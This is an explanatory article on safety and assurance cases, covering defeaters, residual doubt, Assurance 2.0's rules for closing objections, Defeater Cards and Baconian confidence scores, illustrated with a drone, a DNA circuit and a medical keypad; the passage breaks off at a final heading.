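# Residual doubt in safety arguments: how unresolved objections are measured, recorded and reviewed

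## What are a safety argument, a defeater and residual doubt?

An assurance case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system has some critical property. When the property is safety, engineers usually call the document a safety case. Developers write one to justify using a system, such as a reactor, an aircraft or an AI model, and regulators or other reviewers read it before they agree to that use. No amount of evidence settles every question about a complicated machine, so careful developers also record reasons to doubt their own argument, called defeaters. Problems tend to arise after someone answers a defeater, because many answers resolve only part of the doubt.

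*Defeater Cards* (Gohar, Hunter and colleagues, 2026) proposes a standard form for documenting defeaters. One of its worked examples is a small drone that flies beyond its pilot's line of sight. To detect and avoid other aircraft, the drone combines radar, a camera and the position signals that other aircraft broadcast. In glare or partial cloud, the sensor readings conflict and the software switches back and forth between "avoid" and "ignore", so the drone reacts late or misses an aircraft. This happened in 15 of 100 test missions. The remedy on the card is a limit on the camera mount that keeps the lens from pointing too near the sun.

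Suppose the team fits the limit and marks the objection closed. Glare would then matter much less, at least on drones that can take the modification (some airframes can't). But the limit doesn't address cloud or radar clutter, which also causes conflicting sensor readings. The card lists missed intruders and the failure of several sensors together among the remaining risks. Gohar and colleagues left the card's status at "Open". If they had changed it to closed, a reader skimming the list of objections would have seen one fewer, even though the drone would still sometimes have missed an aircraft.

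A claim in a safety argument is a statement about the system that is either true or false, such as that the drone reliably detects nearby aircraft. The top claim is the one the whole case exists to support. Evidence means observations, measurements or experiments, such as flight logs. A reasoning step justifies one claim using the claims below it, and the lowest claims rest on evidence. A mitigation, like the limit on the camera mount, is a change to the system or the argument meant to remove or reduce the problem a defeater points to.

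Many reasoning steps hold only under some condition, and a side-claim states that condition. *Assurance 2.0* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2020), the manifesto for their method of the same name, gives the example of arguing that a software test process is sound. Three claims support the conclusion: the procedure is sound, the means of telling a pass from a fail is sound, and the software under test is the software that will run. All three could be true and the process could still be worthless for another reason. The step therefore needs a side-claim that nothing else threatens the process, and that side-claim needs its own evidence. In the drone's case, the step from "three kinds of sensor" to "reliable detection" depends on the sensors not all going wrong together. Gohar and colleagues point out that when calibration is poor, combining the sensors amplifies their shared errors. The system then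 lacks the redundancy that was the reason for trusting it.

### Rebutting, undermining and undercutting

Defeaters are usually sorted by what they attack. *Evaluating the Effectiveness of GPT-4 Turbo in Creating Defeaters for Assurance Cases* (Khakzad Shahandashti, Belle and colleagues, 2023) defines three types. A rebutting defeater gives a reason why a claim may be false. An undermining defeater gives a reason why evidence may be unreliable. An undercutting defeater points out a flaw in the inference, so that true premises don't guarantee a true conclusion.

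*Eliminative Induction*, by Goodenough, Weinstock and Klein, illustrates all three terms with the keypad of a medical device. The claim is that the keypad's design will not lead users to enter wrong values.

- **Rebutting:** a single press registers as two inputs. If that happens, the claim is false.
- **Undermining:** a design review found no ambiguous markings, but the reviewers looked at an earlier version of the keypad. Their report is no longer evidence about this one.
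- **Undercutting:** the logs show no user errors, and the logs are accurate, but too few people tried the device to run into every confusing situation. The evidence stands and the conclusion still doesn't follow.

Suppose someone argues that Tweety can fly because Tweety is a bird. Three kinds of defeater could apply. If Tweety is a penguin, that rebuts the conclusion. If Tweety is a bat, this undermines the argument because the premise is false. If Tweety belongs to a flying species but is too young to fly, the premise is true but the inference fails.

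Undercutting defeaters are easy to overlook because everything written down can be correct. They often target a side-claim. *Defeaters and Eliminative Argumentation In Assurance 2.0* (Bloomfield, Netkachova and Rushby, 2024) gives an example in which a step splits a claim into separate cases, and the defeater is that the developers overlooked some cases. Even excellent support for every listed case would not answer that objection.

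The type of defeater determines what would answer it. A true rebutting defeater requires a change to the system or a more modest claim. An undermining defeater requires better evidence. An undercutting defeater requires a repair to the reasoning, which more evidence of the same sort won't provide. But it isn't always clear at first which type an objection is. Bloomfield and Rushby (2022), in *Assessing Confidence with Assurance 2.0*, describe someone who suspects that a formal verification (a mathematical proof about software) mishandles processes running at the same time. Until that person investigates, nobody knows whether the fault lies in the claim, the evidence, the argument or the system. The categories also differ slightly between works. The 2020 manifesto has only rebutting and undercutting defeaters, and evidence that is too weak or irrelevant falls under undercutting.

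The drone card is labelled "Evidence Validity", but it holds objections of every kind. Missed aircraft contradict the claim of reliable detection. The software's confidence score is a poor guide to how well the drone is detecting anything, which undermines any evidence that relies on it. The correlated errors undercut the inference that the drone is safe because it has several sensors. The limit on the camera mount helps mainly with the missed aircraft, and only in glare. This is one common way for part of an objection to remain unresolved after the objection is answered, because the card has only one status field for an objection with several parts.

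### Risk, doubt and accepted doubt

People use "doubt" loosely for several things, but doubt about a safety argument is different from risk. Risk combines how likely the system is to cause harm with how bad the harm would be. Doubt about the argument concerns whether the people judging the safety case have good reason to believe the risk is as low as stated in the case. If nobody kept proper logs for a drone, there might be large doubt about its safety case even though the drone is very safe.

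The two are harder to separate when both are probabilities. In *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, Barrett, Fox and colleagues (2025) compare this to weather forecasting. If a forecaster predicts sun tomorrow, and past records show that such predictions fail one time in twenty, she can add that she is 95% confident in the forecast. The 95% applies to the forecasting and the reasons behind it. It would apply in the same way if the forecast were itself a probability, such as a 30% chance of rain.

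Civil aviation illustrates the difference between risk and doubt. In *Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Cases*, Bloomfield and Rushby (2024) calculate that the rules for airliners imply a catastrophic failure rate no worse than about one in a billion flight hours, which is a measure of risk. An assessor might separately be 95% confident that the software contains no critical faults, which leaves a 5% chance that it does. Confidence here is the subjective probability that a claim is true, and numerical doubt is one minus that probability. Bloomfield and Rushby distinguish numerical doubt from doubt in the everyday sense of disquiet about some part of the case, which a defeater records.

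Developers can trade the strength of a safety claim against confidence in it. Barrett and colleagues contrast the claim that an AI system poses no cyber risk with a weaker claim, that the probability of harm above a stated size is at most a stated percentage. Because the weaker claim allows for more risk, it may deserve more confidence. A reader who sees only the confidence figure could prefer the second claim without noticing that it is weaker.

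Residual doubt, in the strict sense of Assurance 2.0, is doubt that someone has examined and decided to accept. Bloomfield and Rushby give the example of a system that tolerates two faults, where the developers have good evidence that two is enough for any expected mission. Three faults could still occur, so the developers consider how likely that is and what the consequences would be. If the risk is small enough, they accept it and record the decision in the case, although the doubt remains.

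According to Bloomfield and Rushby, developers who accept a doubt as residual must show that the chance of having misjudged it, combined with the worst it could lead to, falls below a threshold of concern. They must eliminate or mitigate any doubt above that threshold. The number of doubts also matters. For example, when people review by hand the items that an automatic code checker can't decide, each item may be a minor risk, but they say that ten such items might be all right while a hundred might not be.

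By this standard, the drone's missed-intruder problem is still an unresolved defeater, not yet a residual doubt. Nobody has refuted it, removed it through a change, or accepted it with a justified risk assessment. The card prescribes cautious alerts and emergency procedures such as a quick descent, but it contains no estimate of the risk that remains with those in place and no decision to accept that risk. If the team had marked the problem answered because of the camera limit, it would have been a wrongly closed defeater. Goodenough and colleagues use "residual doubt" for every defeater not yet eliminated, whether or not anyone has examined it, so the term can mean either a considered decision or unfinished work.

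### Indefeasibility

Assurance 2.0 uses indefeasibility, a standard from the theory of knowledge, to decide how much doubt may remain in a case that reviewers accept. In the manifesto, Bloomfield and Rushby require that developers have dealt with every doubt they have identified, and that no credible doubt remains that would change the conclusion. A case does not meet the standard if there may be doubts that nobody knows about, or if nobody has consciously addressed a known doubt.

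Indefeasibility is weaker than certainty because it rules out only credible doubts that would change the decision. The developers of the two-fault system don't have to exclude a third fault, as certainty would require, but they must have considered one and have good reason to think the decision to deploy would stand regardless. A doubt can therefore be true without undermining the case. The premises, too, need only be reasonable or plausible. However, the method requires each reasoning step to be deductive, so that if the claims below it and its side-claim are true, the claim above must be true. Any gap in the reasoning then has to appear as a premise or a side-claim that a reviewer can attack.

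A safety argument could not give certainty in any case. Bloomfield and Rushby calculate that demonstrating the airliner failure rate by testing alone would take about a billion hours, or around 115,000 years. Testing a thousand copies at once would still take more than a century.

Indefeasibility is still a demanding standard, and the hardest part is dealing with doubts nobody has thought of. A developer can't list these, but can offer evidence that a competent team diligently used an accepted method of hazard analysis. This evidence supports the side-claim that the list of hazards is complete, though only indirectly. Goodenough and colleagues concede that in principle people can raise doubts forever, but say that in practice they stop when further doubts no longer seem credible. The people best placed to judge credibility are often those who built the system and want it approved. Rushby's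 main reservations in *The Interpretation and Evaluation of Assurance Cases* (2015) concern this situation, in which a case is custom-made and few outsiders ever review it. Diligence may not be enough there to overcome the human habit of looking for confirmation. Searching for defeaters and recording them helps counter that habit, but reviewers must still judge whether the case is indefeasible, and there is no separate test of whether they have judged correctly.

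### Where the ideas come from

The oldest of these ideas dates to 1620, when Francis Bacon proposed establishing a scientific theory by refuting the reasons why it might be false. Goodenough and colleagues applied the idea to engineering in 2013, and it became the basis of eliminative argumentation, a method that builds confidence in a claim by eliminating reasons to doubt it.

The word "defeater" comes from philosophy, particularly John Pollock's work on defeasible reasoning, in which new information may require revising a reasonable conclusion. An emergency room doctor reasons this way when revising a diagnosis as test results arrive. Pollock distinguished rebutting from undercutting defeaters; Bloomfield and Rushby note that Goodenough's group later added undermining defeaters. Assurance 2.0 uses the concept of a defeater but leaves out most of the logic developed around it. Logics of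 defeasible reasoning are used to determine what one may conclude while premises conflict. In a finished assurance case, no such conflicts should remain, because the developers have resolved each defeater or accepted it openly.

Safety cases grew out of accidents. According to Rushby's history, the British nuclear industry began using them for reactor design in the 1950s, after the Windscale accident of 1957, and a 1965 law made them compulsory. In 1972 a government committee under Lord Robens argued that whoever creates a risk should be responsible for controlling it, and that regulations should set goals and leave the methods open. In 1974 an explosion at a chemical plant in Flixborough killed 28 people. After 167 people died on the Piper Alpha oil platform in 1988, the official inquiry recommended safety cases for the offshore industry, and within a decade reportable offshore accidents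 in Britain fell by more than 75%. It isn't clear how much of that fall was due to safety cases, because other things also changed after the disaster.

These early cases were long narratives. In the late 1970s British engineers were considering an American reactor design that relied more on computers, including for its emergency shutdown. They had no good way to fit computers into the narrative, so they required an explicit argument from the evidence to the safety goals. Aviation's software guidelines, known as DO-178C, instead list 71 objectives for the most critical software without stating the argument that connects them to safety. The 2011 edition does mention an assurance case as one way to justify departing from the usual methods.

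Standards for cars and aircraft specify how much rigour a given level of risk demands. When Barrett and colleagues wrote in February 2025, frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models, had no equivalent standard or list of objectives, so each developer had to work out how much assurance was enough. A safety case suits that position because it lets developers choose their evidence but requires them to explain why it suffices. The fit was not obvious in every respect, since Bloomfield and Rushby had already seen conventional assurance cases work poorly for autonomous systems that depend on machine learning, which is partly why they proposed a stricter method.

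The template that Barrett and colleagues examine has the top claim "Deploying the AI system does not pose unacceptable cyber risk". It supports this with two claims, that the system would give no real help to attackers who use conventional methods and that it poses no risk of novel attacks. Both could be true without establishing the top claim because, read literally, neither covers an AI agent that mounts a conventional attack with no human attacker involved. The template is about misuse, so its developers may have meant to exclude that possibility, but the top claim is broad enough to include it. This possibility is an undercutting defeater, and evidence about how much the model helps human attackers would not answer it.

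## How can a reviewer tell a closed doubt from an open one?

In Assurance 2.0 every claim is true, false or unsupported, and "unsupported" covers anything nobody has settled yet. Fixed rules carry these values from the evidence up to the top claim, so a reviewer who finds the top claim unsupported can trace this down to the objection responsible. An objection that no longer affects any claim is harder to check, because the claims above it have the same values whether someone refuted it, accepted it as tolerable or only marked it as dealt with.

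### True, false and unsupported

A claim with nothing beneath it starts out unsupported, unless it is an assumption, which developers must label and justify and which then counts as true. Bloomfield and colleagues describe evidence as entering the argument in two stages. A lower claim states a measurement, such as how much of the code the tests exercised, and is true as long as the evidence is present. A claim above it states what the measurement means, such as that the program contains no unreachable code.

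To judge the upper claim, developers ask how much likelier the evidence would be if the claim were true than if it were false. One measure of this is log [P(E | C) / P(E | not C)], where E is the evidence and C the claim. Developers judge the claim true if the result is strongly positive, unsupported if it is near zero, and false if it is strongly negative, as when tests meant to show that a program works reveal failures instead. They can make this comparison without putting numbers into the formula. For example, fifty drone flights under a clear sky without a missed aircraft would be about as likely whether or not cloud confuses the sensors, so they would leave a claim about cloudy weather unsupported.

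A reasoning step establishes its parent claim only if every claim beneath it, including the side-claim, is true. Otherwise the parent is unsupported, but not necessarily false, even if a claim beneath it is false. Suppose the step is that a drone will detect nearby aircraft if its radar, camera and broadcast receiver all work. If the camera fails, the argument no longer gives a reason to expect detection, but the radar may still pick up an aircraft. Concluding that the drone will miss the aircraft would be denying the antecedent, the fallacy of inferring "not A implies not B" from "A implies B".

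Defeaters override these values. A defeater may point at a claim, a piece of evidence, a reasoning step or another defeater. If it points at evidence or a reasoning step, the affected claim is the one directly above. While the defeater is true or unsupported, the affected claim is unsupported, however good the evidence beneath it. Even a note such as "something seems to be missing here" can serve as a defeater. An uninvestigated worry therefore has the same effect on the claim as a proven flaw, so a reviewer has to check the defeater's own value to know what to do next. Somebody needs to investigate the defeater if it is unsupported, and the developers must revise the argument, and possibly the system, if it is true.

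A true defeater may only remove a reason for believing the affected claim, without making the claim false. In the medical keypad example, the reviewers did look at an outdated version, but the current keypad may still be clear. When an investigation shows that a defeater is false, the claims above it take the values they would have had without it. Developers can keep the defeater in the file as commentary for readers who have the same worry.

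Clarissa/ASCE, the software for building and checking Assurance 2.0 cases, treats every reasoning step as sound until someone attaches a defeater. It has no box for reviewers to tick when a step seems sound. Bloomfield and colleagues prefer this because a defeater, unlike a tick box, can hold the reason for dissent. The drawback is that a case nobody has challenged can have exactly the same values as one that has survived a hostile review.

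### What it takes to refute a defeater

Engineers who think an objection is a false alarm can attach a defeater to it, called a second-level defeater. This defeater has to do more than contradict the objection, because if the claim is A and the objection is "not A", answering "not not A" just repeats the claim. Bloomfield and colleagues therefore recommend aiming it at some part of the argument behind the objection.

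One worked example is a newly installed electric light. The case that the light is in order rests on the bulb, the switch and the wiring all being in order, plus a side-claim that nothing else needs checking. A defeater to the side-claim is that parts which work today may soon fail. The defeater is true if this applies to any one of the three parts. The electrician can answer the doubt about the bulb, because it is a long-life LED. But nobody has looked into the switch or the wiring, so the defeater remains unsupported, and so do the side-claim and the claim that the light is in order.

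The reply about the LED is an exact defeater, meaning that it negates the claim it targets. If an exact defeater is true, its target is false, and if it is false, its target is true. If it is unsupported, so is its target. A reviewer can draw a conclusion from the falsehood of either claim because the two are opposites, which the claims in a reasoning step usually aren't. Clarissa/ASCE doesn't check whether two English sentences are opposites, so a person has to mark the defeater as exact. In this example, the claim that a bulb is long-lasting and the claim that it will soon wear out are exact opposites only if somebody defines "soon".

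Casting doubt on an objection is not enough to close it. Bloomfield and colleagues introduce second-level defeaters as a way to refute objections, but under their detailed rules an ordinary defeater, even if true, only makes the objection unsupported, and an unsupported objection still blocks the claim. In the 2024 edition of *Assessing Confidence with Assurance 2.0*, Bloomfield and Rushby say that only contradicting evidence or an exact defeater can establish that a claim is false.

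Even refuting every listed reason for an objection doesn't strictly close it. If the electrician also refuted the worries about the switch and the wiring, the objection would still be unsupported under the rules, since there could be a fourth reason. Closing it would require an exact defeater aimed at the objection as a whole, with an argument that the list of reasons is complete.

### A mitigation that answers part of an objection

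The same rules apply to the drone with the limit on its camera mount. Call the claim C and the defeater D:

- **C:** The drone reliably detects all nearby aircraft.
- **D:** When its sensors disagree, the drone misses aircraft or reacts too late.

To refute D, the team would have to show that sensor disagreement does not make the drone miss aircraft or react too late. At best, the camera limit supports a narrower statement about glare, and only for drones that have the limit. The team's exact defeater is therefore unsupported, D still stands, and C is unsupported as well. Under the rules, the result is the same as if the team had never fitted the limit, even though the limit makes the drone safer, so a team may be tempted to mark D as closed.

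A better way out is to split D. Splitting is not itself one of the rules, but it follows from them. The team replaces D with two narrower defeaters:

- **D1:** On drones with the camera limit, sensor disagreement due to glare causes missed or late detections.
- **D2:** Sensor disagreement causes missed or late detections in any other circumstances, such as cloud, radar clutter, or glare on a drone without the limit.

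D is true exactly when D1 or D2 is true. So if the team refutes D1, D is true only if D2 is true. The team still needs evidence to refute D1, such as results from flights towards a low sun with the limit in place. On their card for this defeater, Gohar and colleagues report 50 repeated flights in varying light but give no rate of missed aircraft after the change.

Good evidence eliminates D1. D2 remains, and C is unsupported until the team takes further action. The team could improve the software that combines the sensor data. It could narrow C to drones with the limit in clear weather and show that operators won't fly them in cloud. Or it could accept D2 as a residual doubt.

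Splitting a doubt can remove part of it from the record before anyone has answered it. If the team had written D2 as "cloud and radar clutter cause missed detections", the record would have omitted drones without the limit. The phrase "in any other circumstances" prevents this, but it leaves D2 rather vague, and the team may want to split it again once it knows more.

Assurance 2.0 also has a shortcut that is risky for partial mitigations. After changing a system in response to a true defeater, developers can mark the defeater "addressed", and Clarissa/ASCE then treats it as a comment. If the drone team did this to D, the whole objection would disappear, including the part about cloud. Bloomfield and colleagues mention that developers can instead rework the argument that confirmed the defeater into one that refutes it for the modified system. This is more work, but a team that tried it on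 D would soon find it had no evidence about cloud.

### Accepting what remains

Suppose the team accepts D2, labels it a residual doubt and writes a justification. The rules then give D2 the value "false", which makes C true again, although nobody has shown that D2 is false and, judging by the test data, it is probably true. Bloomfield and Rushby acknowledge that it is odd for developers to become confident that a system has no faults by ignoring doubts that could reveal some. Their defence is that developers may do so only when the risk is insignificant.

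| What people have done about the defeater | Value of the defeater | Effect on the claim it targets |
|---|---|---|
| Raised it, but not finished investigating | Unsupported | Claim becomes unsupported |
| Shown that it is true | True | Claim becomes unsupported |
| Shown that it is false | False | None |
| Accepted it as a residual doubt | False, by designation | None |
| Marked it "addressed" after a change | None (now a comment) | None |

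A refuted defeater, an accepted one and one marked "addressed" all leave the claim alone, so a reviewer has to open the defeater to find out which it is. If it's an accepted one, the next thing to look for is the class of risk. In the August 2025 revision of *Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Cases*, Bloomfield and Rushby use four:

- **Significant:** a single doubt poses a risk above the threshold for concern. Developers can't leave it as residual and must eliminate or mitigate it.
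- **Minor:** a single doubt falls below the threshold, but many of them together might exceed it.
- **Manageable:** a group of minor risks is small enough, in number and combined severity, to stay below the threshold.
- **Negligible:** even many doubts of the same kind stay below the threshold together. Warnings about coding style are an example.

A finished case may contain only negligible risks and manageable minor ones. Bloomfield and Rushby (2024) are stricter in *Assurance 2.0 in a Nutshell*, where they ask developers to eliminate all risks except negligible ones.

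A reviewer can't establish that defeaters are "manageable" by looking at one of them, because the term describes the group. For example, each reason for a self-driving car's vision system to misread a scene may apply very rarely, yet there may be so many reasons that the system fails quite often. On the other hand, if the system misreads only isolated frames and gets the frames before and after right, the errors may hardly matter.

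To accept D2, the team would also have to show that misjudging it carries little risk, but at worst a misjudgement could lead to a mid-air collision. The drone card lists late evasive manoeuvres in two of eight test flights and an overall severity rating of moderate to high. Cautious alerts and a quick descent might reduce the risk, but the team would have to test them in cloud and clutter. Until then, it could defend only a classification of "significant".

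Sometimes the worst case is hard to work out. For example, when people review the items that an automatic code checker couldn't decide, nobody knows in advance what a missed bug would do. Bloomfield and Rushby suggest collecting statistics on how often these reviewers make mistakes, and considering what would happen if they were wrong every time. Even if each missed bug showed up very rarely, all of them together might cause failures unacceptably often. The developers would then need a better checker or a second kind of analysis.

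The classes depend heavily on judgement, and for now Bloomfield and Rushby leave both the risks and the threshold to expert review. In the 2022 edition of *Assessing Confidence with Assurance 2.0*, they listed human review of a code checker's undecided items as a possible negligible risk, though they also warned that such risks could add up. In the 2024 edition, they listed the same example under "minor". If the scheme's designers can reclassify an example, two assessors could easily disagree about D2.

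If a reviewer suspects that the claims beneath a reasoning step don't entail the claim above it, Bloomfield and Rushby want developers to investigate and eliminate that doubt rather than leave it as residual, because it could have serious consequences. The possibility of a third fault in a system built to tolerate two also leaves a gap in the reasoning, but it can remain a residual doubt because developers know exactly what the gap is and can estimate the risk.

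### What a usable record contains

Someone reviewing the case years later needs to know why each defeater was given its value. According to Bloomfield and Rushby's 2022 edition, the text attached to a defeater can record where the objection came from and what the developers did about it. They may have added an assumption, changed the argument, or ruled the objection out of scope and done nothing. An objection ruled out of scope deserves a second look, because it was removed from the argument without being answered.

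The Defeater Cards that Gohar and colleagues published in June 2026 are a more detailed attempt at such a record. They reviewed 46 papers, most of them on safety cases and some on neighbouring subjects such as the documentation of AI models. Two of them coded the papers independently and reconciled their differences, and the group combined the resulting themes with its own experience to arrive at 16 documentation criteria. Four of these matter most for partial mitigations:

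- **Limits:** where the mitigation applies and where it stops working.
- **Remaining risk:** what could still go wrong with the mitigation in place.
- **Triggers for reopening:** which events or changes should make someone reconsider the defeater.
- **Resolution status:** where the defeater stands now, and how people decided that over successive reviews.

The card has fields for limits and remaining risks. On the drone card, both fields contain what a reviewer needs to split D, and the reviewer could write most of D2 from them alone.

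Triggers for reopening a defeater don't have their own field. The "Event/Trigger" field is mainly for the conditions that set off the problem, such as glare, although it can also hold anticipated changes like a new regulation. The drone card doesn't specify when to revisit the defeater, but it records that the real flights took place over the Arizona desert and that the analysis assumes sensor noise is the same in every environment. The first flights in a wetter, cloudier place would therefore be an obvious time to reopen the defeater, as would a new airframe or an update to the software that combines the sensor data.

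Gohar and colleagues ask for triggers on "unresolved or evolving defeaters". Accepted defeaters probably need them even more, because they have no effect on the argument and are easy to forget. An unresolved defeater still blocks a claim, which gives the people working on the case a reason to return to it. Automatic monitoring helps only partly. Gohar and colleagues point out that existing systems need someone to specify the triggers in advance and don't handle changes of context.

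Status is the weakest part of the cards. Gohar and colleagues suggest statuses such as "open", "mitigated" and "residual". A reader who sees "mitigated" learns that somebody did something about the doubt, but not whether it was enough. Their other case study shows the problem with a circuit made of DNA strands that has to register the order in which its inputs arrive. In laboratory experiments the timing drifted. After the concentrations of the inputs and the length of the "toeholds" (the short ends where strands first bind) were adjusted, timing stayed within 5% of predictions under controlled conditions. The card gives the status as "Mitigated".

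Much of the objection remains open, though. The remedy doesn't cover changes in salt concentration or long storage. The circuit is still sensitive to temperature and to ageing chemicals, and timing errors may accumulate when several circuits are chained together. The remedy also allows toeholds of 5 to 7 nucleotides, even though the drift appeared consistently at 6 to 7. A reviewer would have to ask whether the new concentrations make the longer toeholds safe.

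Under the rules of Assurance 2.0, nobody has refuted this defeater as written. A more accurate record would split it into drift under controlled laboratory conditions, which the new measurements may refute, and drift in storage, heat or chained circuits, which is still open. The word "mitigated" could then go in the description of the change, and the status field could record only whether each defeater is open, refuted or accepted.

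It isn't yet clear how much the cards help. Gohar and colleagues tried them on the drone and the DNA circuit and published twelve further cards, but they haven't run a user study. They report that people wrote cards reviewers could understand, but this is based on their own experience, not a measured comparison. They also warn of "defeater hacking", in which developers leave out or misclassify objections to make a case look robust. A developer could fill in every field of a card and still do this.

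### What software can check

Tracking defeaters by hand is tedious in a large case, because an objection near the bottom can affect claims many levels up. Bloomfield and colleagues noted in May 2024 that the Clarissa/ASCE software could not yet reason about false claims. The 2025 revision of *Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Cases* describes an add-on that applies the rules for defeaters. It shows which defeaters people have refuted, which are still active, and which parts of the argument the active ones call into question. Developers can also give each active defeater a severity label, and the tool calculates the totals.

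In the 2022 edition, a defeater's severity was labelled 4 for significant, 3 for minor and 2 for negligible. The default label, 1, meant that nobody had determined the severity. Sorting the list from highest to lowest would therefore misleadingly put the unassessed doubts at the bottom, below the negligible ones.

In *Automating Semantic Analysis of System Assurance Cases using Goal-directed ASP*, Murugesan, Wong and colleagues (2024) translate the whole assurance case into a logic program, a set of facts and rules that a computer can query. People, with some help from a language model, first restate each claim in the form "object O has property P in environment E". The program then tries to derive the top claim. If it can't, it tries to derive the negated claim and returns the result with a list of the unresolved defeaters responsible.

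The translation distinguishes a defeater that has been proved false from one that merely hasn't been proved true. Under the rules that Bloomfield and colleagues and Murugesan and colleagues use, the program can't derive the claim until developers supply a proof that the defeater is false. If the program could instead ignore any defeater that hadn't been proved true, every uninvestigated doubt would drop out of the case.

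This kind of analysis can also find problems that nobody has recorded as defeaters, if someone has written a rule describing what to look for. Murugesan and colleagues demonstrate this on ArduCopter, open-source autopilot software for drones. One of their rules requires evidence that the software meets its intent, is correct and is innocuous, and the program can report which of these is missing. Another requires the developers to have completed every type of assessment, and the program traced a failure to the security assessment. They also write rules for pairs of statements that can't both be true, such as a claim that a system has no vulnerabilities and a claim that it has residual security risks.

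A similar rule would be useful for the drone. If an engineer wrote a rule that no system can both detect all nearby aircraft and have a remaining risk of missing some, the program would flag the conflict between C and the team's record of what the camera limit leaves unsolved. But someone has to think of the rule and put the remaining risk into a form the program can read. Murugesan and colleagues report positive feedback from people who write and evaluate cases in aviation and nuclear power, but give no figures for how many real gaps the analysis found or missed.

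None of these programs can determine whether an answer to a defeater is true. Suppose an engineer replies to D with "the camera limit keeps the lens away from the sun", attaches a test report and marks the reply as an exact defeater. The tool relies on that marking to treat the two statements as opposites, and it checks only that the report is present. It then sets D to false and C to true, and the display shows no active defeater. The reply is true and the report may be excellent, but neither has anything to do with cloud, so the defeater has been wrongly closed even though every check passed.

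Software is similarly limited in handling triggers for reopening a doubt. Adelard, which sells ASCE, offers a summary of every change to the evidence and the argument, and a user can approve the changes item by item. The drone team can see from this summary that someone has replaced a test report, but still has to work out whether the new report affects the reasons for closing D1 or accepting D2.

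For this reason, Bloomfield and Rushby want the assessor to end with a "sentencing statement", a written judgement on whether the system is adequately safe. Under the headings they suggest, the assessor states, among other things, that they have actively explored doubts and identified what evidence could disprove the judgement. If a drone with the camera limit missed an aircraft in glare, that would be such evidence, and D1 would be open again.

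## What does the number of resolved defeaters show?

A large assurance case can contain a hundred or more defeaters, so the people deciding whether to approve a system may want a single figure for the developers' progress. Eliminative argumentation provides one. *Toward a Theory of Assurance Case Confidence* (Goodenough, Weinstock and Klein, 2012) proposes that confidence in a claim should depend on how many reasons for doubting it have been identified and how many of those have been eliminated.

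On this view, a successful test raises confidence only if it eliminates a particular doubt. If 15,000 successful tests are enough to eliminate a doubt about a system's failure rate, another 15,000 do not raise confidence further. In *Incremental Assurance Through Eliminative Argumentation*, Diemert, Goodenough and colleagues (2023) use the Nimrod, a British military aircraft that crashed in Afghanistan in 2006, to illustrate the danger of relying on a good record. The inquiry found that everyone involved in the safety case had assumed the aircraft was "safe anyway" because the fleet had flown for 30 years. Anyone writing an eliminative argument would have had to say which hazards those 30 years ruled out.

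### A program with four blocks

Goodenough and colleagues' main example in 2012 is a small program made of four blocks of code. They consider only "egregious" errors, which cause a failure every time the faulty code runs. A single test runs blocks 1, 2 and 4 and passes. The claim is that no block contains an egregious error, and it has eight defeaters:

- **Rebutting:** each of the four blocks might contain an egregious error. The test eliminates three of these doubts and leaves block 3, which gives 3|4.
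- **Undermining:** the method of telling a pass from a fail might be wrong, the test might have used an old version of the program, or the record of which blocks ran might be mistaken. Nobody has looked into any of these, which gives 0|3.
- **Undercutting:** there might be an egregious error even if every block has run successfully. The definition of "egregious" rules this out, which gives 1|1.

The total is 4|8, read as "four out of eight". x|y means that people have resolved x of the y defeaters they have identified. Goodenough and colleagues call this a Baconian probability, after Francis Bacon.

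One of the four resolved defeaters was false by definition, yet it adds as much to the score as a successful run of block 1. The score also covers only the listed blocks. To conclude that the whole program is free of egregious errors, the developers must also show that they didn't overlook a block. Until they do, the score for that claim is 4|9.

Scores for claims can be added only if the claims share no doubts. Suppose two claims score 3|4 and 2|3, and the open doubt in both is whether the team tested the right version of the software. Simple addition gives 5|7, with two doubts open. But there are only six distinct doubts, one of them open, so the combined score is 5|6. The claim above these two has at least one more doubt, about the step that leads to it.

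### Why 3|4 doesn't mean 75%

A score of 0|4 means that nobody has eliminated any of the four identified doubts about a claim, though the claim may still be true. A score of 4|4 means that all four have been eliminated, though there may be others that nobody has identified. A score of 2|4 can't be simplified to 1|2, because 2|4 leaves two doubts open and 1|2 leaves only one.

Goodenough and colleagues compare the score with an ordinary probability. If each block has a one in a thousand chance of containing an egregious error, the probability before testing that the program has none is 0.999<sup>4</sup>, or about 0.996. After the test, only block 3 is in doubt, so the probability rises to 0.999 and the Baconian score goes from 0|4 to 3|4. They prefer the score because it shows what the test achieved, whereas the probability was already high before the test.

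However, the score would still be 3|4 if block 3 were much riskier than the others. If it had a one in fifty chance of containing an egregious error, the test would reduce the chance of an error somewhere in the program only from about 2.3% to 2%.

The score also depends on how the developers divide up the argument. This program has only two paths, so they could list one doubt for each path instead of one for each block. The same test would then score 1|2 instead of 3|4, although the only code it missed is still block 3. Goodenough and colleagues give this example and conclude that people can't compare Baconian scores directly.

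### A better search and a padded list

Suppose the drone team from the earlier sections has identified ten defeaters and resolved eight. One of the two still open is the objection that the drone misses aircraft when its sensors disagree. The score could then change in three ways:

| What happens next | Resolved | Identified | Still open | Is the drone safer? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 8 | 10 | 2 | No |
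| A better search finds five more defeaters | 8 | 15 | 7 | No |
| The team adds twelve trivial defeaters and resolves them | 20 | 22 | 2 | No |
| The team fits the camera limit, splits the sensor objection and refutes the part about glare | 9 | 11 | 2 | Yes |

The drone is no more dangerous after the score falls from 8|10 to 8|15, because the five new doubts already applied to it when the team made the first list. The team should probably be less confident than it was, unless it had already allowed for gaps in the list, but it now knows what to investigate. A manager who judged the team by its score would penalize it for searching more thoroughly.

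If twelve more doubts are added and resolved, the drone's score goes from 8|10 to 20|22, but the drone and its two open doubts stay the same. Anyone who misread the scores as percentages would see a rise from 80% to 91%, even though the twelve added doubts could be ones that no sensible reviewer would have raised.

Of these changes, only the camera limit makes the drone safer, and it has the smallest effect on the score. Without the split, it would have had no effect, because the original objection would still be open.

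In their 2013 paper, Goodenough and colleagues advise readers to pay little attention to the total and to look at the doubts that remain. This solves the problem of padding, because two doubts are open before and after it. But the better search raises the number of open doubts from two to seven, and a team that never searched would have none. Readers therefore need to know what the open doubts are and how the team looked for them, and the score includes neither.

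### Objections to counting

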